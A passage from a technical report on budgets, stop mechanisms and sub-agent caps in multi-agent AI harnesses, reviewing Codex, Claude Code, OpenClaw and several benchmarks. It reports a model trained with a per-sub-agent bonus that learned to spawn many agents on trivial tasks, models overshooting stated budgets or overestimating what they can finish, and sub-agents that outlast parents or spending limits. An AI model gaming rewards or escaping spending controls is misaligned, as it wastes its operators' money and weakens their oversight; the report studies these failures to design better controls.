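| Research by three agents, 50 topics | Fixed budgets and a limit on searches, against no limits | Budgets never added up to more than the total |
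| Logic puzzles, 50 problems | Three contracts with different time and reasoning allowances | 70%, 76% and 86% solved, rising with the allowance |
| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |

In the code experiment, average use fell from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. That is 7% of the 50,000-token budget, so the budget itself can rarely have stopped a run. Most of the saving must have come from the limit of three rounds, from a few very expensive runs in the group without a budget, or from the messages showing agents their token use. Agents with a contract made half as many calls, and each call used about a fifth as many tokens.

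They also solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily have missed a real loss. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that a budget can be tightened without solving fewer problems.

The research experiment is the closest of the four to a delegation tree. Its 50 runs produced no violations of the conservation rule, which is reassuring but unsurprising, because the software checked the rule when it handed out the budgets. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan point out that software of this kind can measure what a call used only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not interrupt the current one.

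Quality scores also varied much less with contracts (the standard deviation was 1.75, compared with 9.07 without them). Most of that difference came from a single disastrous run without a contract. The crisis experiment had a similar case, in which an agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

The puzzles were a more direct test of a smaller allowance. The tightest contract allowed 30 seconds per puzzle and no extended reasoning, and 26% of attempts under it ran out of time. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, 10% did.

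None of the experiments let agents start sub-agents freely. The research agents worked one after another in a fixed order, so they never drew on the budget at the same time, and the tree didn't grow. The results support limits on repeated work by a few agents, but they provide little evidence about 20 sub-agents drawing on a shared budget at once.

### Codex's shared budget

In June 2026, OpenAI added a budget to Codex that a whole tree of agents shares, called a rollout budget. The code change *rollout budget implementation (2/N)* (rka-oai, 2026) explains that the first agent and all its sub-agents subtract their tokens from one ledger as each response ends. The budget is off by default, according to *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026).

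Users can give input and output tokens different weights. With a weight of 0.1 for input and 1 for output, a call that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 counts as 11,000 tokens against the budget. At the prices in this report's examples, an input weight of 0.2 would match the ratio of input to output prices before caching.

The budget may not count cached input. OpenAI's description of its tests mentions only output and non-cached input, while Vaughan says the input weight covers cached tokens too. The difference matters for long-running agents. In rulestack's median run, 97% of the tokens were cache reads, and a budget that ignored them would miss a large part of the bill.

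The count could also restart when a user resumes a saved session. An automated review of OpenAI's change warned that it would start from zero, giving the resumed tree a second full allowance. Vaughan writes in *Token Budget Overruns* that spending carries over within a thread. Anyone who depends on the limit should test whether the count survives a resume. Undoing a turn does not refund its tokens, because Codex has already done the work.

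When the budget runs out, Codex lets each agent finish its current response and ends the agent's turn when Codex next records token use. An agent that is running an hour-long test at that point may therefore finish the test and receive one more response before it stops. OpenAI's follow-up change, *abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026), calls the limit "intentionally a soft boundary".

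Codex's goal mode, which used half of the input tokens in Relux Works' archive, also has a token budget. According to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), Codex keeps starting new turns until either the budget runs out or the model decides that it has reached the goal.

### Stopping the whole tree

A limit helps only if reaching it stops every agent. In Claude Code, the option `--max-budget-usd` sets a maximum in dollars, but until July 2026 background sub-agents kept running after the session had reached it. Ishikawa lists the fix in version 2.1.217, released on 21 July. Claude Code now refuses new sub-agents at the limit and stops the ones that are running. Background sub-agents were already the default when the fix was released, so the fault affected normal delegation.

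A complete stop has five steps:

1. Cancel the orchestrator, so that it can't respond to its sub-agents' failures by starting replacements.
2. Refuse all new dispatches from anywhere in the tree, and remove any that are waiting in a queue.
3. Cancel the sub-agents and everything below them.
4. Save finished reports, partial results and a record of the actions already taken.
5. Look for orphans, which are agents or commands that are still running although their parent has gone.

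If the harness cancels 20 sub-agents while their orchestrator is still running, the orchestrator may treat the cancellations as failures and retry all of them. The harness also needs a record of which agent started each sub-agent. In Claude Code, a nested sub-agent can sometimes outlast its parent, so a harness that traces the tree only through running agents might miss it.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes a cascade stop that covers most of these steps. When a user stops a parent's run, OpenClaw cancels its sub-agents and all their descendants and prevents selected queued ones from starting. It keeps the results of sub-agents that have already finished but cancels any pending delivery of those results, because a late report could wake the parent and restart the work.

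If OpenClaw can't cancel everything, it reports an error instead of a successful stop, and the `/stop` command shows how many sub-agents stopped and how many didn't. The user can then inspect the remaining ones and try again.

The cascade has exceptions that a user could easily miss. Commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running. One of the programming commands for ending a chat affects sub-agents only if it names a particular run. And when a parent finishes normally or runs out of time, its sub-agents continue. This is useful if the parent has delegated a long job on purpose, but it means a time limit on the orchestrator doesn't limit the rest of the tree.

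Restarting the software may not stop the tree either. After a restart, OpenClaw resumes the sub-agents that the restart interrupted if it can confirm who authorized them, but not those that a user explicitly stopped. The Codex user whose session restarted 76 times had a similar problem, because the same sessions came back whenever the application opened. The software therefore has to keep a lasting record of each stop.

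If a sub-agent has no recorded end and OpenClaw can't find a program running it, OpenClaw normally stops counting it as active after two hours, or after a longer time limit if the run had one. But the documentation warns that these counts don't prove whether anything is running. After an emergency stop, a developer should also check the provider's usage page to see whether token use has stopped.

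### What a hard stop destroys

If the harness stops a payments reviewer after 19 of its 20 turns, the developer has paid for nearly all of the work and gets no report, unless the harness saves the transcript. In Li and colleagues' Kimi Code run, the deadline cut off 18 of 20 sub-agents this way.

An interrupted change can do more harm than a lost report. Suppose a sub-agent is renaming the function that checks permissions, and the budget runs out after it has updated seven of the twelve files. The payments service may no longer start. If the sub-agent was working in its own copy of the code, the developer can discard the copy. If it was working in the shared directory, someone has to find out which files it changed.

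An agent may also repeat a command if the harness interrupts its turn after the command has run but before the history shows the result. The change *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, by Graika, jif-oai and Traut, made Codex add a hidden note to the history saying that the turn was interrupted. It also added a test that later turns don't repeat the interrupted turn's side effects. A note to the model is weak protection for payments and emails, so the receiving system should also recognise and ignore repeated requests.

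These drawbacks are a reason to stop between actions where possible, as Docker and Codex do. If the problem is runaway spending, waiting for a response to finish costs only cents. But if a sub-agent is deleting the wrong files, the harness should interrupt it immediately and accept a half-finished change.

### Warnings, pauses and money for a summary

A warning is the mildest way to slow a tree down. Docker's display changes colour as a budget runs low, which helps only if a person is watching. Codex shows each agent the remaining budget at the start and again whenever the total passes a set threshold.

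Agents don't always act sensibly on this information. *BAGEN* (2026) tested agents by asking them, partway through a task, whether they could still finish within the token limit and how many more tokens they would need. Vaughan reports that the leading models were consistently too optimistic, and that stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a stated budget when it was tight.

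A shared total is also easy to misread. If 20 agents each see that 100,000 tokens are left and each plan to use 20,000, together they need 400,000. A message that also gave the number of active agents, or each agent's own share, would be more useful.

A pause stops the spending without ending the run. The harness holds all further calls until a person decides whether to raise the limit, which suits a large task that is going well. TokenOps works roughly like this, since an operator can resume a halted run. But a run that pauses at midnight waits until morning, and by then the provider has probably deleted the run's cached text. People may also approve the extra money as readily as they approve other requests. Docker has no option to continue, and users have to edit the settings file to raise a budget.

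The third option is to reserve some money for an orderly finish. When only the reserve is left, the harness blocks new dispatches and gives each agent one last turn to report what it has done and what remains. In the payments example, final reports from 20 reviewers would cost about $0.60. The orchestrator could need about $0.22 more for its summary, assuming a context of 50,000 tokens that is no longer cached and a response of 2,000 tokens. The total is about 16% of a $5 budget, slightly more than the reserve that Ye and Tan suggest for coordination.

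A reserve suits unattended runs best, because it needs no one to answer a prompt and the run still produces a report. It leaves less money for the work itself, and it doesn't help if an agent is stuck in a tool call and never takes its last turn, so it needs a time limit as well. The harness also has to refuse all other tool calls during those last turns, or an agent could spend the money for its report on another search.

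## How many sub-agents a task needs, and what a tight cap costs

A budget limits how much a tree of agents may spend, but it doesn't determine how many agents should share the money. Sub-agents can add cost without improving the result if the cap is too high, while a large task takes longer or ends incomplete if the cap is too low. The right number depends on how much of the work can run in parallel and whether more agents improve the answer or only produce it faster.

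### The limit on speed-up

Suppose that a share p of a task can run in parallel, and the rest has to happen in sequence, such as planning the work and combining the reports. With n agents, the task gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, shows how much faster a task gets as agents are added. If 80% of a task can run in parallel, 5 agents make it 2.8 times faster and 20 agents make it 4.2 times faster. No number of agents can make it more than five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. A one-hour task takes 22 minutes with 5 agents and 14 with 20, so the last 15 agents save about seven minutes.

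The cost rises with each added agent. If an agent needs five turns to find its way around the code, and those five turns together cost about $0.12 with caching, the total is $0.60 for 5 agents and $2.40 for 20.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the parallel work divides evenly. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, instead calculates speed-up by dividing the subtasks' total duration by the sum of the longest subtask's duration and the overhead. Four ten-second subtasks with one second of overhead give a speed-up of 40/11, or about 3.6.

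When one subtask takes much longer than the others, most of the agents can be unnecessary for finishing quickly. Suppose eleven files in the payments review take five minutes each and the twelfth takes 15. Five reviewers would finish in 15 minutes, as fast as twelve, because one can take the long file while the other four share the rest.

Under these formulas, lowering the concurrency cap from 20 to 5 makes the 80% task take one and a half times as long, but every sub-agent still runs. A tight cap on the total number of sub-agents can do more damage, because once the run reaches it, the orchestrator has to do the remaining work itself or leave it undone.

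### When more agents give a better answer

Running several independent searches can improve the result as well as the speed. If each search has a 30% chance of finding an obscure document, four searches have a 76% chance and eight have a 94% chance, so the second four add only 18 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the agents search in different ways and that the orchestrator recognises the right document.

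The other main case is material that doesn't fit in one context window. SwarmBench, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, includes questions about sets of documents that average over 200,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16.1 on these questions when working alone and 40.4 as an orchestrator. On a task that involved finding and downloading files, it scored 40.1 alone and 34.3 as an orchestrator. The orchestrator could choose other models for its sub-agents, so some of the gain on the long documents may come from those models.

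### Anthropic's research system in 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), an influential early account of these benefits, describes an orchestrator that sends out sub-agents to search the web in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the work among sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

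The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean, for example, a rise from 30% to 57%. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores. The multi-agent system also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp's web research problems, so a single agent with a much larger token allowance might have closed part of the gap.

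Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Anthropic then added rules to the orchestrator's prompt that tied the number of agents to the difficulty of the task. Simple fact-finding should take one agent and 3–10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four sub-agents with 10–15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten with clearly divided responsibilities.

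Anthropic gives no figures for how well the rules worked. The rules have an advantage over a fixed cap because they allow fewer agents for a simple question than for a hard one. But they set no maximum for complex research, and a model can misclassify a task. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

### Coding: small gains at several times the cost

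Lyu and colleagues have since tested this on coding tasks. On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it can't see, and hidden tests measure the result. They compared a single agent with one that could run up to 20 sub-agents at once.

On 30 randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 76.2% to 77.4% and its average cost per task from $5.69 to $18.32. Runs with and without delegation took about the same time. With two later models, delegation raised scores by 1.5 and 4.7 points, and a single task accounted for more than half of the 4.7-point gain. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as delegation.

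Even these gains are uncertain for any particular task. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup differed by about seven points on average. When the researchers repeated the comparison, the effect of delegation switched between a gain and a loss on 10 of the 30 tasks.

Delegation helped more on hard tasks, but a cheaper change produced much of the same gain. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and almost quadrupled the cost. Telling a single agent to examine the original program's behaviour thoroughly before starting raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer, sub-agents added only 2.8 points. A cap based on the older model's results would probably be too high for the newer one.

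Forcing an agent to delegate can also lead to a worse design. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) required at least five sub-agent tasks in a project to build software that serves a language model. One orchestrator gave 18 sub-agents separate components and settings to improve. This produced a series of patches to the existing design rather than a redesign that changed how the parts fit together.

### Office work: the model matters more than the permission to delegate

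Ding and colleagues compared delegation with a single agent on MS-Eval, their benchmark of 166 office and research tasks. They judged in advance that 89 tasks called for sub-agents and 77 did not. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each model's choice differed from that judgement. The last two, calculated from the published indices, show results relative to the single agent's, which is set to 1, and cover only tasks on which the model delegated. The cost figures are further limited to tasks the model solved.

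| Model | Delegated when unnecessary | Didn't delegate when useful | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 0.74 | 2.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | 1.05 | 2.13 |
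| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 1.02 | 2.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost every task and solved a quarter fewer of those tasks than it did alone. MiniMax M3 rarely delegated, but did about as badly. Kimi K3 was the only model that improved in success, speed and cost, although it did not delegate half of the tasks labelled as needing sub-agents. That casts some doubt on the labels, which the researchers based on their view of how to divide the work rather than on a measured benefit.

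Good advice on when to delegate didn't remove the extra cost for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers gave it their own delegation plan for each task, it solved about as many tasks as a single agent and took 13% fewer critical steps, the benchmark's measure of speed, but the tasks it solved cost 3.2 times as much.

Some apparent gains did not come from using sub-agents. The researchers examined 625 cases in which the setup with delegation did better, and in 305 of them the main agent had done all the work itself.

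Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, found a similarly weak link between delegation and results. They tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in two harnesses, only one of which offered sub-agents. In the harness with sub-agents, Claude Fable 5 delegated in 89% of its runs and started 4.9 sub-agents per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 397B delegated in 12–13% of runs.

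The eight models that used both harnesses scored an average of 1.2 percentage points higher in the harness with sub-agents, though Fable 5 scored slightly lower. Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of its runs, gained 7.5 points, the only statistically significant improvement. The harnesses also differed in other ways, such as a guard against repeated tool calls, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

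In a sample of 74 failed runs by the three best models, most errors came from faulty reasoning about documents the agent had already found. Having more sub-agents read more files wouldn't correct those errors, which helps explain why extra agents made so little difference.

### More parallel agents don't guarantee more speed

SwarmBench tests orchestrators more directly because the main agent can't use tools and has to delegate. On its eight tasks, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score at 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5. The small model Qwen3 30B had the lowest, at 25.2. All the orchestrators chose sub-agents from the same pool of models, so the gap comes largely from how they divided the work and combined the results.

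Gao and colleagues also compared the average number of sub-agents running at once with the time saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel but saved no more time than Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Sub-agents that wait for each other or repeat each other's work take up slots without shortening the run.

Spending more helped on mathematics and file downloads, but often didn't help on the other tasks. The orchestrators were usually weakest at combining the reports, and raising a cap gives such an orchestrator more reports to combine.

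### Search tasks that benefit from larger teams

Research on web search provides better evidence for large teams. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) introduced ScaleMAS, in which agents share their findings, and tested it with one to 16 agents while keeping the model the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 38.1% with one agent to 60.0% with eight and 65.3% with 16. On average, the first seven extra agents added about three points each, and the next eight less than one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, accuracy levelled off after eight agents.

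*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, proposes a formula for such diminishing returns. With N sub-agents working for time t, it predicts a performance score of

100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to data. The formula could help a team choose between more sub-agents and more time, but it can't prove that returns diminish, because the researchers built that assumption into it. They also assumed that enough agents would eventually reach a perfect score, which doesn't fit the results on SWE-bench Verified, where scores levelled off.

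Besides enlarging a group, a system can use more agents by letting sub-agents delegate. In *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a sub-agent can do this when its part of a search turns out to have parts of its own. A request for data on car models, for example, may require a list of brands, then the models of each brand, then the details of each model. Each agent receives a goal and one of four search modes: look up one fact, follow clues and verify candidates, divide a list among parallel agents, or collect the members of a set of unknown size. In every mode except the first, the agent can start more agents and use their reports to decide whether it needs others.

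The researchers also tested a depth limit of one, meaning that only the first agent could delegate. All the results below use the model GLM-4.5. The last two rows give F1 scores, which combine the share of correct table cells a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Benchmark | Single agent | One layer of sub-agents | Full WebSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy | 50.5 | 63.5 | 68.0 |
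| WideSearch, F1 | 64.6 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| DeepWideSearch, F1 | 46.6 | 55.8 | 58.4 |

The first layer brought most of the gain on two of the three benchmarks. The further 4.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus amount to nine of 200 questions and could be chance, but the extra layers helped on all three benchmarks. Extra layers don't always help, though, since ROMA, another system with recursive delegation, scored 42.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, below the single agent.

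Song and colleagues report even larger gains on hard questions, including a rise from 0% to 35.7% on BrowseComp-Plus. That comparison is misleading because they defined a hard question as one the single agent had failed three times. The same agent would probably have solved some of them on a fourth attempt.

WebSwarm also shows how to avoid unnecessary agents. Before dividing a broad search, it sends a scouting agent to check how the information is arranged on the web. If a few pages contain most of the answers, it starts only a few agents to extract them. Without the scout, F1 scores barely changed, but the average number of web tool calls rose from 137 to 240 on WideSearch and from 204 to 331 on DeepWideSearch. The researchers acknowledge that even with the scout, WebSwarm needs more model calls than a single agent.

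### Training models to delegate only when it helps

Developers can also train a model to choose a better number of sub-agents, so that it reaches the cap less often. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, so the reward has to encourage delegation only when it is useful.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which training alone produced runaway delegation. The model earned a bonus for the number of sub-agents that succeeded, so it learned to start many of them on easy, unnecessary tasks, and their number rose uncontrollably. This bonus grew with every extra successful sub-agent, whereas a bonus for the success rate would at least have had a maximum.

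A small charge for each handoff, by contrast, favors fewer handoffs. In *History Matters* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, minus 100 points for every dollar it costs. Each handoff adds 5% to the cost of the model that answers. If that model costs $0.001, the score drops by 0.1 points, and each handoff lowers it by another 0.005. This charge is tiny compared with the 1 point for a correct answer, so it discourages a handoff only when passing the question on makes little difference.

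Other methods penalize the cost of the whole run. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards the result and a complete, workable plan, and subtracts the execution cost. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) balances correctness against cost with an adjustable weight. *COLLATOR* (2026) compares two plans that differ in a single detail, so the difference in reward shows the value of that detail. For example, comparing plans with and without an extra reviewer would show whether the reviewer was worth its cost.

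*AOrchestra* (2026) fine-tunes the orchestrator on expert examples. It also offers a second method, practical for companies that can't retrain the model they use, which leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly revises the orchestrator's instructions after measuring performance and cost.

None of these methods replaces a cap. Academic systems still train orchestrators with far fewer agents than the hundreds in some commercial systems, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). A model that has learned to pick sensibly among a few agents may not do so among hundreds.

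### Do tight caps prevent waste or block useful work?

Supporters of tight caps can point to the coding and accounting results, where extra agents mostly added cost. Anthropic's early system shows that an orchestrator may start 50 sub-agents when one agent would do. In these settings, a cap of four or five would probably have lowered quality only a little.

But a tight cap prevents only some of the waste. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on nearly all the MS-Eval tasks that didn't call for it, and if it starts three unnecessary sub-agents on such a task, a cap of four allows them all. Preventing this requires better judgement by the model or a rule about when to delegate.

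Critics of tight caps can point to large searches. *SearchSwarm* gives a rough measure of how much worse a model trained to delegate would perform under a cap of zero. The model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp with sub-agents and 52.0 on a sample of 200 questions without them. The 16.1-point gap is large, though the two scores come from different sets of questions.

In another strong coding example, Lyu and colleagues had agents rebuild a program that displays differences between files, in runs that continued long after an agent would normally have stopped. The setup with sub-agents finished 16.2 points ahead of the single agent and was also clearly ahead at equal cost. On another program, it finished 20.4 points behind. The lead rests on one run per setup, while two further runs with sub-agents on the other program also ended below the single agent. The effect may therefore be large in either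 direction, depending on the program.

Logs from ordinary use can make tight caps look better than they are, because hard tasks use more resources and also fail more often. This probably explains why wrong answers in *SearchSwarm* involved many sub-agents. Benchek and colleagues similarly found that, at any given budget, agents scored lower on tasks where they spent more, yet raising the budget improved their scores. A company that sees failures among its largest trees therefore can't conclude that a lower cap would have prevented them.

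Their budget experiment also shows that the same limit can affect models very differently. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with $1 per task and 55.2% with $50, while Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% with $1 and only 4.7 points more with $50. A generous limit did no harm, and three models scored slightly higher with a limit of five million tokens than with none, perhaps because seeing the remaining allowance made them finish their answers. The experiment tested single agents, but a cap on sub-agents could have similarly uneven effects.

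The evidence favours a low default cap on how many sub-agents run at once, because this mainly makes tasks take longer. For tasks with many independent parts, it favours a looser cap on the total number of sub-agents. It doesn't support using one number for all tasks.

### No direct test of the cap

None of the studies found for this report varies a cap on sub-agents per turn, at once or in total while keeping the model and tasks the same. The ScaleMAS experiment comes closest, but it fixed the number of cooperating agents, whereas a cap lets an orchestrator use fewer. Lyu and colleagues compared no sub-agents with up to 20 at once and tested nothing in between. Song and colleagues varied a limit on depth, but lowering it removed some of WebSwarm's search modes as well as the extra layers.

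An orchestrator told that it can start only four sub-agents might plan the work better than one allowed 20, but it might also give each sub-agent too much to do. Running the same tasks with caps of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 could show which effect is larger.

### Choosing a number

Without such a test, the number of independent parts in the task is the best starting point. Two parts are independent if the agents working on them don't need each other's results or change the same files. The payments review has at most twelve independent parts, so more than twelve first-layer reviewers would only repeat work. If one file takes three times as long as the others, five reviewers working at once would finish as soon as twelve, so five is a sensible concurrency cap for that layer.

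The total cap has to allow for later steps. The review needs 24 sub-agents, including verifiers. If one in five fails and needs a replacement, that becomes about 29 dispatches, so a total cap of 30 is reasonable. A cap of twelve, chosen because there are twelve files, would cut off most of the verification.

When the orchestrator doesn't know how many parts a task has, it can send a small first wave of sub-agents to find out, as WebSwarm's scout does. Capping that wave at two or three does little harm, and its reports give the orchestrator a basis for requesting more.

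The next step is to measure what each increase in the number of agents adds. With eight agents, ScaleMAS used about 20 million tokens per BrowseComp-Plus question. If each agent uses an equal share, going from one agent to eight takes about 80 million tokens per additional correct answer, and going from eight to 16 takes about 380 million. At $0.30 per million tokens, the earlier price for cached input, each additional correct answer costs about $24 in the first case and $113 in the second. A company that values a correct answer at $50 should stop at around eight agents.

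Reliably detecting that a higher cap raises the success rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 runs at each cap, while detecting a rise to 70% takes only about 90. Running the same tasks at both caps reduces these numbers somewhat. A team that tries 50 tasks and sees no clear benefit from a higher cap should keep the lower one, because the higher cap will certainly cost more and may not help.

Coordination overhead is easier to track. AWS's *AGENTCOST01-BP04 Design agent hierarchies and delegation patterns that reduce coordination overhead* recommends the shallowest hierarchy that can manage the work. Its example target is for supervisors to use no more than 15% as many tokens as the workers. If that ratio rises as the cap is raised, a larger share of the tokens is going to managing sub-agents. A low ratio doesn't prove that the sub-agents are useful, since 50 unnecessary reviewers could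 also keep it low.

Some tasks will still need more agents than expected, so the harness should allow an increase with approval. When a run reaches its cap, the orchestrator could list the parts it hasn't started, the money spent and the number of extra sub-agents it is requesting. A person can then decide on ten more agents at once instead of one at a time. For an unattended run, the developer can approve one increase in advance, say from 30 to 45, provided the orchestrator lists specific unfinished parts and the budget can cover them. If the run reaches the new cap, it stops and waits for approval.
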